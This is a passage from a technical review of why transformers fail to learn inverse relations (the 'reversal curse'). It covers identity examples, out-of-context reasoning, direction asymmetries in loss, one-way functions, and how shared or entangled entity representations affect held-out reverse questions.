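| Contribution of the forward relation | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| "lamp" with the reverse relation | 0.98 | 0.54 | −0.02 | −1.02 |

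The forward relation lowers every animal's score by the same amount and raises every object's score by the same amount, because its answer is always an object. Its negative does the opposite. So the assumption narrows the six candidates to the three animals, but it can't distinguish between them. Adding the relation leaves fox's lead over owl and hen at 0.44. That lead comes from the entry for lamp → fox, which is zero without the identity examples.

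Still, the model needs the assumption. If the reverse relation had a vector that was never used in training, that vector would contribute almost nothing, and the first row of the table would determine the answer. The model would then answer "lamp" with "lamp", as it learned to do from the identity examples.

To support the assumption, Ma and colleagues cite the finding that word vectors satisfy king − man + woman ≈ queen. This supports the idea that relations correspond to directions between words, but it is weaker evidence that a language model's vectors for "husband of" and "wife of" are opposites, as the proof assumes.

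### Inputs that share an answer become alike

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) give a more geometric explanation of why identity examples work. They study analogies, in which a model may transfer a property from one entity to another if the two share a different property. They prove that training a simplified one-layer transformer on the shared property makes its value matrix map both entities to nearly parallel vectors. Whatever the model then learns about one entity also applies to the other.

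Two-hop questions fit this pattern once the data include identity examples. Fox → lamp and lamp → lamp have the same answer, so the vectors for fox and lamp align, and the model can apply what it learned about the lamp's colour to the fox. When a GPT-2 model was trained with identity examples, the cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) was 0.96, and accuracy on the two-hop questions was 99.7%. Without identity examples, the similarity was 0.02 and the accuracy was 0%.

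The same steps would produce an inverse, though Xu and colleagues don't discuss inverses. Fox and lamp align because both map to lamp. The model has also learned fox → fox. If that mapping carries over to lamp, the result is lamp → fox, the inverse of fox → lamp.

If this parallel is right, the order of training may matter. Xu and colleagues prove that the transfer succeeds when a model learns what the two entities share before it learns the property to be transferred, and fails when it learns about each entity separately before it gets the example that connects them. In GPT-2, accuracy on analogies was 100% with the first order and 0.7% with the second. For inverses, the connecting example is the forward pair, so identity examples learned well before it would not help. This would fit pretrained models, which can repeat a name long before they are trained on a new fact about it, yet still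 suffer from the reversal curse. But the effect of order was weaker in pretrained models. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned by Xu and colleagues, got 86% with the first order and 53% with the second.

### The link to out-of-context reasoning

Ma and colleagues also show that reversal with identity examples is a disguised form of out-of-context reasoning, a task that transformers were already known to solve. In this task, a model combines separate facts from its training data to answer a question that none of them answers alone. Huang and colleagues give the example of people who live in Paris and speak French. The model trains on both facts for some of these people, but for Raul it learns only that he lives in Paris, and it has to infer that he speaks French.

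In their one-layer experiment, 80 people were divided into 20 groups of four, each group with its own city and language. The training data gave the city of everyone but the language of only one person per group. A model with separate output and value matrices learned to infer the other languages, while a model with a single merged matrix fitted the training data equally well and did not. The theory matches this. For the merged matrix, the margin of the correct language over the other languages is zero. For separate matrices, it is at least the smaller of 1 and

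√(m_train / m_test)

where m_train and m_test are the numbers of people per group with and without a stated language. With one and three, this comes to about 0.58.

To turn reversal into this kind of task, take a husband and wife called Bob and Alice, and treat "Alice's husband" as a person in his own right. The training data then provide three facts:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
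- The name of Bob is Bob.

In the test, the model must name Bob's wife. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, just as two people may live in the same city, so the model can transfer the wife of "Alice's husband" to "Bob." The second fact is an identity example in different words because it leads from Alice back to Alice.

Proposition 3.5 in the paper makes this exact. Both tasks have the same test questions and lead to the same minimisation problem. The identity vector only has to lie halfway between the forward and reverse vectors, which no longer need to be opposites. This condition still fixes the meaning of the untrained reverse relation by tying it to two relations that the model has trained on.

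Huang and colleagues found that the same bias also links facts with no real connection. They fine-tuned five language models on invented associations, for example between a person's sport and favourite music, and tested them on people whose favourite music the data didn't state. Llama-3-8B gave the associated answer an average rank of 0.63 among ten candidates, where 0 is the top rank. For true pairs of city and language, the average was 0.00. The mechanism therefore fills in entries whether or not the inference is valid, and when a mapping is one-to-one, the entry happens to be the correct inverse.

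### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

In a pretrained model, no one can set the vectors of the relations by hand, and names usually consist of several tokens. Ma and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, on 100 randomly matched pairs of real names. One version of the task used husbands and wives, another parents and children. The data for the first version took these forms:

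| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Forward fact | The husband of Alice is → Bob |
| Plain identity example | The name of Alice is → Alice |
| Reworded identity example | The husband of Bob's wife is → Bob |
| Reworded forward fact | The name of Alice's husband is → Bob |
| Test question | The name of Bob's wife is → Alice |

Accuracy on the test questions was close to zero with forward facts alone, but reached nearly 40% on both versions of the task with the full set of examples.

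The wording of the training examples greatly affected accuracy on the reverse questions. A model trained on forward facts and plain identity examples for both partners, including "The name of Bob is Bob", never learned to answer them. Replacing the plain example for Bob with the reworded one raised accuracy to 6%, and adding the reworded forward facts raised it to nearly 40%.

The main obstacle was that the model can learn a shortcut from "The name of Alice is Alice", which is to copy whatever name comes after "the name of". It then answers that the name of Bob's wife is Bob. The model began giving this answer within a few steps on all three training sets, and with plain identity examples it never stopped. The same wrong answer appears in the one-layer theory when the reverse relation has no effect and "lamp" leads to "lamp". The reworded forward facts counter the shortcut, because the correct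 answer to "The name of Alice's husband" is not Alice.

This may explain why Lin and colleagues, in the earlier version of their paper, reported that adding identity examples brought pretrained models no significant gain on real two-hop questions. They suggest that pretrained models already have the ability the examples teach, and they found signs of it when they asked models to repeat a token.

### Do the reworded examples give the answer away?

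A reworded example such as "The husband of Bob's wife is Bob" doesn't contain the reverse fact, because it doesn't name Bob's wife and would be equally true if he were married to someone else. Likewise, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" doesn't name the husband and would be true whoever he was. No training example has Bob in the question and Alice as the answer, so the model can only learn the pairing from the forward facts.

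The examples do show that "husband of" and "wife of" undo each other, and they introduce the phrase "Bob's wife", which appears in the test question. They may also train the model on something close to the reverse fact. If the model represents "Alice's husband" much as it represents "Bob", learning that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice also strengthens the association from Bob to Alice.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude from their comparison of training objectives that reversal needs a signal that makes the model predict the source entity, here Alice. The identity examples do this, since "Alice" is the answer to "The name of Alice is". But their questions don't mention Bob, so the model has to make the connection from Bob to Alice itself.

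The method adds no reverse facts, but whoever writes the examples must know which phrase expresses the inverse, and the mapping must be one-to-one. For example, "The child of Bob's parent is Bob" is correct only if Bob has no siblings. In the experiment, every person has one partner, so this problem doesn't arise.

### Long names and weight decay

Accuracy depended heavily on name length. It reached 100% for short numbers such as "34" (one or two tokens) but only 7% for long names such as "Annaliese" (three to five tokens). The theorems cover only single-token entities, and the results come closest to them when names are nearly that short.

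With longer names, the mean reciprocal rank rose to about 0.7 in the first 300 steps while accuracy stayed at zero. The model had learned to complete a name from its first token, but it couldn't yet produce that first token from the partner's name. Later it began to rank the correct answers first, but by such a small margin that the test loss hardly fell, and accuracy fluctuated from step to step. The one-layer solution also suggests a small margin, because its reverse entry is smaller than its forward one.

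Some training choices favoured the method as well. Ma and colleagues kept the examples about each pair together in one batch instead of shuffling them, a grouping that doesn't occur when a model trains on ordinary text. They also searched for the best weight decay among 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and when it acts on two matrices that are multiplied together, it directly pushes their product towards a smaller nuclear norm. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that it significantly reduced the rank of such products (the number of independent directions they use), including the product of the value and output matrices, where the one-layer theory places the inverse.

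Language models usually train with less weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the default value of 0.1 leaves the attention matrices near full rank, so weight decay probably does little to favour shared structure in ordinary pretraining. Raising it has a drawback, since Kobayashi and colleagues also found that forcing these matrices to low rank can make a language model worse. Lin and colleagues found that stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights recovered much of the accuracy that their models lost when each item had several possible chains.

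## Whether the inverse is harder to learn when it is trained directly

The proofs so far concern models that were not trained on the inverse. A model could also fail on reverse questions because the inverse is harder to learn, even when the training data includes every reverse pair. In that case, adding reverse examples would close only part of the gap between the two directions.

The inverse of a random code should be no harder to learn than the code itself when it is trained directly. Swapping the two columns of a random pairing gives another random pairing, so if both columns hold the same kind of string, neither direction has a built-in advantage. This argument fails when several inputs share an output, or when the mapping follows a rule that is easier to apply than to undo.

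### Random strings with one or several inputs per output

Sahasrabudhe's test uses 40,000 pairs of random strings of letters and digits. A branching factor K sets how many input strings (A) share each output string (B). With K = 1, the mapping is a bijection. With K = 5, each A still has one correct B, but each B has five equally correct A strings.

When an input has K equally likely correct answers, even a perfect model has a loss of ln K. This minimum is the entropy floor, and the excess loss is the measured loss minus the floor. The floor is zero for the forward direction.

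Sahasrabudhe trained GPT-2 Small, a transformer with about 124 million parameters, from random weights in each direction. The comparison model was an MLP that reads all eight characters at once and outputs all eight at once. The table gives the excess losses in nats, the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms.

| K | Transformer, forward | Transformer, inverse | Transformer gap | MLP gap |
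| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Sahasrabudhe concludes that left-to-right transformer training makes inverses harder to learn, beyond what their ambiguity requires.

### What a loss of 3.60 means

The loss at K = 1 is close to ln 36 ≈ 3.58, which would be the loss of random guessing if the transformer predicted one of 36 possible characters at a time. It instead predicts tokens from GPT-2's tokeniser, which merges common character pairs into single tokens. A random eight-character string therefore has fewer than eight tokens, and guessing gives a loss above 3.58 per token.

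The paper's formula sums the loss over the tokens of a string, but the reported values look like averages per token. Guessing a whole string would give a loss of 8 × ln 36 ≈ 28.7 nats, while the highest loss in the paper is 5.06. That value comes from the weakest runs with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, and it is the same for K = 5 and K = 8. If 5.06 is roughly the loss from guessing one token, a string has between five and six tokens, and the K = 1 model's loss is about 20 nats per string.

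So the transformer had learned something, but not the code. A model that had memorised the 40,000 possible answers and guessed among them at random would have a loss of ln 40,000 ≈ 10.6 nats per string. The transformer did worse than that in both directions, unless the strings average fewer than three tokens. The gap of 0.00 is therefore between two directions that the transformer failed to learn. The MLP's result at K = 1 is better evidence that neither direction of a bijection is harder to learn, because its losses of 0.48 and 0.50 per character are far below the 3.58 expected from guessing.

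Averaging the loss over tokens also makes the subtracted floor too high. A transformer that gives each of the five possible answers equal probability has a total loss of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats per string, mostly on the first token or two, because those tokens usually determine the rest. That is only about 0.28 nats per token, so subtracting the full 1.61 from a per-token loss makes the inverse look easier than it was. With a per-token floor, the transformer's gap would be about 2.5 nats per token at K = 5 and 2.6 at K = 8, more than twice the reported values.

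For the MLP, subtracting ln K happens to be nearly right. The MLP predicts the eight characters independently and can't use the first to narrow down the others, so it has to spread its probability over about five characters at every position. The two models so have different minimum losses. The MLP also made 50 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.001, while the transformer made 20 with a rate of 0.0001, so the MLP's smaller gap can't be attributed to architecture alone.

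Even a larger gap would not show that direction is the cause. With the floor added back, the transformer's inverse loss hardly changes with K (3.60, 3.68 and 3.65), and only the forward loss falls. The number of different answers in the forward direction drops from 40,000 to 8,000 at K = 5 and 5,000 at K = 8, while the inverse direction always has 40,000. The model therefore trains on each forward answer five or eight times per pass. The benchmark shows that a many-to-one mapping is quicker to learn than its one-to-many inverse, but this may be only because it has fewer answers to memorise.

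Using a per-token floor also changes the results for pretrained models. When training started from GPT-2's pretrained weights, the reported gap was only 0.06 nats at K = 5, and the inverse had the lower excess loss at K = 8. With the per-token floor, the gaps are about 1.4 nats at K = 5 and 1.5 nats at K = 8. LoRA did poorly on the inverse at every size, with raw losses between 4.75 and 5.06. Sahasrabudhe calls this a capacity wall, but the learning rate rose with the size of the added weights, so the runs don't isolate the effect of capacity.

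### Later experiments

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) removed the ambiguity by adding a selector, a short code that picks out one of the K answers, so that the inverse again has one right answer. In the toy code, if five animals stood for "lamp", the question would be "lamp, number 3".

A small four-layer transformer learned this inverse in two stages. Within a few hundred steps, its loss fell to ln K, which means it had learned the K candidates for each string but was not using the selector. The loss stayed there, often for thousands of steps, until the model learned to use the selector for nearly all strings at about the same time. The length of this plateau depended on the number of pairs, not on K. With 10,000 pairs, it lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5 or 36.

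The forward direction was slower to learn in this experiment. At K = 5 it took 2,650 steps, compared with 600 for the inverse with a selector, and at K = 36 it took 13,050, compared with 7,600. Sahasrabudhe attributes this to the inverse questions coming in groups that share a string, which lets the model reuse what it has learned about the group, whereas it has to memorise each forward pair separately. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because each comes from a single run and the forward answers were six characters long, while the inverse answers were four. The results still show that a transformer has no general handicap on inverses.

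Sahasrabudhe also tested whether forward training helps a model learn the inverse faster afterward. Inverse training was 1.31 times as fast after forward training at K = 36, but 0.75 times as fast at K = 5. Waiting times in repeated runs of the selector task varied by 22% to 71%, so neither figure clearly differs from no effect. If forward training had left a usable inverse in the weights, the speed-up should have been large.

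Results are similar for facts stated in sentences. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that an autoregressive model trained on both the forward and the reverse wording answered questions about people's jobs almost equally well in the two directions. A model can therefore learn an inverse that only requires memorising pairs when it is trained on that inverse directly. Difficulty in learning the inverse doesn't explain why the model fails without reverse examples. Another explanation is needed, such as the one in the proofs of Zhu and colleagues, where forward training leaves the weights for the reverse direction unchanged.

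### Why the total loss should not depend on direction

There is also a general argument that direction shouldn't matter for whole sequences. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Conditioning each token on the tokens after it instead gives the same product. A perfect model of the data therefore has the same total loss whether it predicts tokens forwards or backwards.

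Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the 81 products of two single digits, written like 3 × 4 = 12. Read forwards, each factor costs ln 9 ≈ 2.20 nats and the product costs nothing, for a total of 4.39. Read backwards, the costs for this example are:

- The final 2 costs 1.91, because 12 of the 81 products end in 2.
- The 1 costs 1.10, because 4 of those 12 are equal to 12.
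- The factor 4 costs 1.39, because it is one of four possibilities.
- The factor 3 costs nothing.

The total is again about 4.39, even though the reverse question "which factors give 12?" has several answers.

In *Reversal Invariance*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) makes the stronger claim that training on a body of text and training on its reversal are the same problem, apart from a relabelling of tokens and positions, so the two should have indistinguishable learning curves. The proof doesn't establish this, because it reverses both the text and the attention mask, which controls which tokens the network can use. The network therefore still predicts each token from those that came before it in the original text. Ordinary training on reversed text makes it predict each token from those that originally came after it. The best possible loss is the same for ordinary training in either direction, but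 a given network isn't guaranteed to get equally close to it in both.

Such a symmetry would not remove the reversal curse either, because a model trained on reversed text would learn to follow "lamp" with "fox" but not "fox" with "lamp".

Ordinary text does show a small difference between the directions. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in reading direction. With 405 million parameters, the English model reached a loss of 2.880 forwards and 2.902 backwards, a difference of 0.76%. The difference for French was 2.65%. They call this difference the arrow of time. It grew with context length and generally with model size, and the smallest English model did slightly better backwards.

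Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticised the method in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, partly because Papadopoulos and colleagues had retrained the tokeniser on reversed text. That objection applies only to a control experiment, since the main comparison used one tokeniser for both directions. Luo and colleagues then trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers under stricter rules, with the text scrambled for some models. Forward models still had slightly lower losses than backward ones, and the difference again grew with model size. A difference this small can't explain a reversal curse in which answers are no better than chance.

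### Bijections that are easy in only one direction

One direction can be harder to learn even when the best possible loss is the same in both, because a model may be unable to compute the best prediction. Papadopoulos and colleagues demonstrate this with prime numbers. Multiplying 19 by 23 to get 437 is easy, but factoring 437 takes a search, such as trying 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. The mapping from pairs of primes, smaller one first, to their products is a bijection, because every product has only one such factorisation.

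They trained a forward and a backward transformer on 100 million examples made from primes below 100,000. Each of the following predictions has a lowest possible loss of zero:

| Prediction | Loss in nats |
| --- | --- |
| The product, given both primes | 4.55 |
| The larger prime, given the product | 8.41 |
| The smaller prime, given the product and the larger prime | 0.02 |

Without the product, the loss on the larger prime would be 8.98 nats, so the product lowered the backward model's loss by only 0.57 nats. The model did learn to divide, since it predicted the second prime almost perfectly once it had the first. The forward model was also far from perfect at multiplying.

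Factoring large numbers remains hard. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents have lowered the cost of attacking 1,024-bit RSA keys, which rely on this difficulty, but that 2,048-bit keys remain secure. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports unconfirmed rumours of a larger breakthrough.

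The primes in the experiment are small enough that a simple program can factor their products immediately, so the result shows only what this transformer learned from its training and doesn't establish a hard limit. There are about 46 million possible pairs. A model large enough to memorise them all could treat the products as arbitrary labels, and multiplication would then be no easier to learn than factoring. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore expect the asymmetry only when there are too many pairs to memorise.

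An inverse can also be harder to learn without being hard to compute. For example, a mapping might replace every bit after the first in a row of 25 with 1 if it differs from its left neighbour in the original row and 0 if it doesn't. Each new bit depends on at most two original bits, but recovering the last original bit requires adding all 25 new bits and checking whether the sum is odd. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that transformers learned such linear mappings better when each output depended on fewer inputs. Inverting a mapping with few dependencies usually produces one with more. They suggest that human languages may tend to have rules that are simple in the forward direction, which would explain the arrow of time in text, but they tested the idea only on artificial data. The effect there was small. After six changes to a mapping the models had already learned, the loss was 0.367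 forwards and 0.387 backwards.

The extreme case is the one-way permutation from cryptography, a bijection on n-bit strings that a program can compute quickly but that no fast program can invert, except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that such permutations exist, though much of cryptography assumes that one-way functions do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proves that if one-way permutations exist, models limited to polynomial time have a higher total loss when f(x) comes before x than when x comes first, and the difference grows faster than log n. The assumption can't simply be dropped, because according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), if there were no one-way functions, any distribution over bit strings would have an approximately accurate next-bit predictor.

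To test this, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* used rule 30, which updates each cell in a row of 0s and 1s from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe that many steps of the rule are hard to undo. The rule isn't quite a bijection on a closed ring of cells, because all 0s and all 1s both turn into all 0s. A transformer trained on eight steps of the rule reached the lowest possible loss in the forward direction, but its loss in reverse stayed above the minimum.

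Scoring every candidate is also impractical for such mappings, because inverting a one-way permutation on 64 bits this way would take up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) forward queries.

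## Whether models learn the inversion rule from other pairs

A person who sees owl → brick with brick ← owl, and hen → spoon with spoon ← hen, can learn that ← reverses →. If they have seen fox → lamp but not its inverse, they will answer "fox" when asked to complete lamp ←. The other pairs show them the rule, but only fox → lamp tells them which animal goes with the lamp. In a held-out pair test on an arbitrary bijection, a transformer also has to learn the rule from other pairs and apply it to a pair it has seen in only one direction.

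The proofs of Zhu and colleagues don't settle whether a transformer can learn the inversion rule through training, because their one-layer transformer ignores the relation token and has nowhere to store the rule. Larger transformers can store it, but the results of the two main experiments on them conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that answers in the missing direction were no better than chance. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) report a transformer that ranked the right answer first for most of the held-out questions.

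### A test with 200 pairs

Zhu and colleagues used a vocabulary of 800 tokens. They drew two separate sets of 200 tokens, called A and B, paired them by a random bijection, and kept two further tokens for → and ←. The model trained on 140 of the pairs in both directions. For each of the other 60, one randomly chosen direction went into the training data and the other into the test. This gave 340 training sequences and 60 test questions. The model used the GPT-2 architecture, with 24 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, and trained for 3,000 epochs. The reported results are averages over 10 random seeds.

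The model learned the training sequences almost perfectly, but on the test questions the probability of the right answer stayed where it started or fell. For comparison, a uniform guess over 800 tokens has a loss of 6.7 nats.

A model could beat that figure without inverting anything. If it learned only that the answer to a ← question always comes from set A, it could guess among 200 tokens, for a loss of 5.3. About 170 of those tokens are answers to other ← questions in the training data, so ruling those out would leave about 30 candidates and a loss of 3.4. The trained network did worse than either strategy. It likely assigned most of the probability to tokens it had learned as answers to other questions.

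An average loss can hide a few successes, because a confident mistake can cancel out a correct answer. The logits of the trained model are more informative here. Zhu and colleagues plotted them in four square grids, with a row for each input entity, a column for each possible output entity, and the correct partners on the diagonal:

| Pairs | Direction | Logits on the diagonal |
| --- | --- | --- |
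| 140 trained both ways | A to B | Large |
| 140 trained both ways | B to A | Large |
| 60 trained one way | The trained direction | Large |
| 60 trained one way | The missing direction | Close to zero |

The theory predicts this pattern for a one-layer model, but it appeared in a network with 24 layers, to which the proof doesn't apply. The grids show the logits when the input is an entity without a relation token, so they measure how strongly one entity leads to another rather than how the model answers the full question. The test loss covers the full question, and the two measures agree.

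Zhu and colleagues also found the reversal curse in models with 12 and 48 layers, with three ways of representing token positions, with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, with entities made of two or three tokens, and with embeddings frozen at their random starting values.

The reversal curse did not appear when the forward fact was in the prompt. The control for this was a model trained on seven-token sequences that state a pair, then an equivalence sign, then the same pair reversed. The model could complete the reversed half for combinations absent from its training data, which requires only copying the first token of the sequence.

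Strong weight decay was not enough to make the network learn a shared rule here, even with 140 demonstrations that the relation is reversible, although it helps in the experiments with identity examples. The learning rate was 0.01 and the weight decay 0.9, so each step shrank every weight by about 0.9%, far more than is normal in training language models.

### A test with up to 100,000 entities

Wang and Sun treat the reversal curse as a case of the binding problem. In neuroscience and cognitive science, the binding problem is how a system whose knowledge is spread over many units keeps track of which pieces of information belong to the same thing. If a model represents "lamp" one way when it reads the word and another way when it predicts it, the model has failed to bind the two representations into one concept.

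Their first experiment gives each entity one learned embedding, so the model doesn't have to assemble an entity from the pieces of its name. The data contain six relations, each paired with its inverse, and between 2,500 and 100,000 training entities. After 3 million training steps, the mean reciprocal rank on held-out reverse questions ranged from 0.81 to 0.975.

These scores are high, since ranking 2,500 candidates at random would give an MRR of about 0.003. A correct answer ranked below first scores at most one half, so an MRR of 0.81 means that the model ranked the correct answer first at least 62% of the time. An MRR of 0.975 means that it did so at least 95% of the time.

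The scores are somewhat inflated because Wang and Sun report the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that did best on the test items. Someone who didn't know the reverse answers couldn't tell which checkpoint to keep, and the final one might be worse. But picking the luckiest checkpoint of a model that was guessing would not raise its MRR from 0.003 to 0.81, so at some point in training the model could predict inverses it had never trained on.

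### How a shared embedding can carry the inverse

A small piece of algebra shows how this is possible. Suppose that each entity v has a single embedding e(v), used both when v is in the question and when v is a candidate answer. Suppose also that the forward relation acts on embeddings as a matrix R and the reverse relation as a matrix S. The two logits for fox and lamp are then

forward: e(lamp) · R e(fox)

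reverse: e(fox) · S e(lamp)

If S is the transpose of R, these two numbers are equal for any embeddings, so every training step that raises the score of "lamp" as the answer to the forward question also raises the score of "fox" as the answer to the reverse question.

In two dimensions, R could be a quarter turn to the left. If the embedding of fox is (1, 0), then R takes it to (0, 1). Training on fox → lamp pulls the embedding of lamp towards (0, 1). The transpose of R is a quarter turn to the right, which takes (0, 1) back to (1, 0), the embedding of fox.

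The model can't learn from the pair fox → lamp that S should be the transpose of R. It has to learn this from the other pairs, which are trained in both directions, since a single arrangement of their embeddings fits both directions only if R and S undo each other. Training on fox → lamp in the forward direction places lamp's embedding where S can map it back to fox's.

This arrangement is impossible in the two simplified models in the theorems of Zhu and colleagues, but it was possible in their 24-layer experiment. Each entity there was a single token with a learned embedding, and GPT-2 by default uses the same embedding table for input and output. The trained model still did not reverse the pairs. A network can also fit the data by storing each direction of each pair separately, and the loss on the training pairs does not penalise this.

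### Why the two experiments might disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Wang and Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entities in pairs trained both ways | 280 (8 to 700 in variations) | 2,500 to 100,000 |
| Relations, each with an inverse | 1 | 6 |
| Training steps | Under 20,000 in the main test | 3 million |
| Entity embeddings | One per entity, learned or frozen | One per entity, learned |
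| Result on the missing direction | No better than chance | MRR of 0.81 to 0.975 |

The evidence is clearest for embeddings. Zhu and colleagues compared learned with frozen embeddings and found the reversal curse with both. Freezing the embeddings should prevent the rotation in the example above, because forward training could no longer move the lamp's embedding. Learned embeddings allow the rotation but evidently don't guarantee it. So Wang and Sun's success may require one learned embedding per entity, but that can't fully explain it.

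The number of pairs is a plausible explanation. Both groups varied it, but Wang and Sun's smallest training set has more than three times as many entities as Zhu and colleagues' largest. There may be a threshold between these sizes. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* provides some support for a threshold, since its small models began to apply symmetry and inversion quite suddenly once the training data contained enough examples, and then reached about 95%.

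It is unclear why more pairs should help. One possibility is that a few hundred pairs are so easy to store in both directions that a network gains nothing from learning a rule. With 100,000 entities, storing each pair once and adding a rule for the reverse direction takes much less capacity than storing every pair twice. Another possibility is that a few hundred examples don't determine the reverse relation precisely enough, so what the model learns about ← works only for the pairs it trained on.

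A large number of facts isn't enough by itself. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 1,000 entities and 20 relations that Coda-Forno and colleagues later used. The paper's 12-layer transformer scored close to zero on the held-out reversals, even though one in eight training sequences stated a fact and its reverse side by side. The test has fewer entities than Wang and Sun's but more relations, so the result also counts against the idea that several relations per entity are enough.

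With only one relation, a token such as "lamp" never appears as an input in the training data if its reverse question is missing, so the model has no chance to learn how to process it. With several relations, "lamp" can be an input in questions about its other partners, which gives the model some training in processing it. The entities in Lampinen and colleagues' data did appear as inputs in this way, but the model still failed.

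Training length remains untested as a separate factor. Zhu and colleagues used 3,000 passes throughout, which is less than a hundredth of the 3 million steps in Wang and Sun's main experiment, though the model did see each training sequence 3,000 times. Networks sometimes start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, a phenomenon known as grokking, and the 24-layer model might have done so with more training. Its test loss showed no sign of improvement, but test loss is also flat before grokking begins. Training the 200-pair model for 3 million steps and the 2,500-entity model for 20,000 would settle the matter.

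### Two-token names

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name to make the entities more like words in ordinary text. The model's score on the held-out reverse questions fell to 0.0%.

This is the most important result for language models, because the entity names they process nearly always span several tokens. It also agrees with other evidence on names. Zhu and colleagues found the curse with names of two and three tokens, though also with single-token names, and Ma and colleagues found that long names greatly weakened the effect of identity examples in a fine-tuned Llama model.

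But *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports that decoder-only transformers could overcome the reversal curse after training from scratch on an invented family tree, in which every person had a first, middle and last name. This is a different kind of problem, because relations such as husband, father and son constrain one another. If B is the husband of A and C is the son of B, then B is the father of C. A model may therefore infer a missing fact from facts about other relatives, which a random code doesn't allow.

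When names have two tokens, the model has to combine both tokens to identify the entity in a question and produce two tokens to answer, and different entities may share a token. Wang and Sun propose two causes for the reversal curse, which they call inconsistency and entanglement. Both get worse when the model has to build its entities from names.

### Inconsistent representations

When a question contains a person's name, such as "Mary Stone", the network's early layers combine "Mary" and "Stone" into a vector that represents the person, and later layers use that vector to look up facts. When the name is the answer, the network instead has to produce an output vector that gives "Mary" a high logit and then, with "Mary" in its input, another that gives "Stone" a high logit. Next-token prediction doesn't require the vector that represents the person to resemble either output vector.

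In the quarter-turn example, the model could answer the reverse question because forward training had moved the lamp's only embedding. If the lamp instead has one embedding as an answer and another as the subject of a question, forward training moves only the first. The reverse question uses the second, which hasn't moved, so the model may apply the rule to the wrong embedding even if it has learned the rule perfectly.

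This explains why one embedding per entity helps. It also means that the weights contain both the rule and the fact but don't connect them, unlike in the proofs of Zhu and colleagues, where no rule exists.

But inconsistency may not account for every such failure, since the 24-layer model of Zhu and colleagues had single-token entities and still failed. Even with a shared embedding table, the model's deeper layers could plausibly transform an entity it reads until the result no longer resembles the embedding it predicts. The logits don't show whether this happened.

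A second set of results from Lampinen and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They trained a transformer on 4,096 codebooks, each of which maps 40 input tokens to some of 128 output tokens. For some codebooks, a few of the pairs appeared only in the codebook's written definition and never in a message encoded with it. The model could recite the definition, but it could use those pairs to encode a message only when the definition was in the prompt. It failed without the definition even though the input token is the source and the output token is the target in both settings.

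Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is one case of a broader failure. They argue that training on one task stores information in a form suited to that task and leaves out what would be useful only for another. The two explanations are partly compatible, since representing an entity differently in each task is also a kind of inconsistency. But a remedy that only aligns subjects with objects would probably not fix the failure on the codebooks.

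### How an update to one entity leaks into others

The second proposed cause, entanglement, concerns what happens when the network has to compute the representation of an entity from shared weights. Let α be the vector that enters a layer when the model reads one entity's name, and β the vector for another entity. The layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, so the representations of the two entities are

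a = Wα and b = Wβ

Suppose a training example concerns only the first entity, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to a. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to W is gαᵀ, and a gradient step with learning rate η changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η gαᵀ

The two representations change by ΔWα and ΔWβ:

Δa = −η (αᵀα) g

Δb = −η (αᵀβ) g

The first change is intended. The second is a side effect that moves b in the same direction as a, even though the example did not involve b. The side effect is αᵀβ / αᵀα times the size of the intended change.

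With one learned embedding per entity, α and β are one-hot vectors that select different rows of a table. Then αᵀβ = 0, so updating one entity's embedding doesn't change the other's. If α and β instead count the tokens in each entity's name, they overlap when the names share a token. For example, "Mary Stone" and "Mary Field" are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) over the tokens Mary, Stone and Field. This gives αᵀα = 2 and αᵀβ = 1, so every update to Mary Stone's embedding moves Mary Field's half as far.

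Small leaks add up when there are many entities. In a layer of width 768, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.036. If 100,000 other entities each get one update of equal size in unrelated directions, their combined leak is about √100,000 × 0.036 ≈ 11 times as large as a single update to the entity itself.

This does limited harm to facts in the training data, because further training on them corrects the error. A held-out inverse isn't corrected this way. It depends on the lamp's representation staying where the forward fact put it, and no training example tests whether the reverse question still maps that representation to the fox. Leaks can therefore make the model get the inverse wrong while the training loss stays near zero.

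The leak term also gives a way to think about the design of the network:

- **Width.** A layer four times as wide has half the leak from each unrelated entity, because random directions overlap less in more dimensions.
- **Depth.** Every layer that helps to compute an entity's representation has its own α and β, and so adds its own leak. Extra layers can make the vectors of different entities more distinct, but they also give each update more shared weights to disturb.
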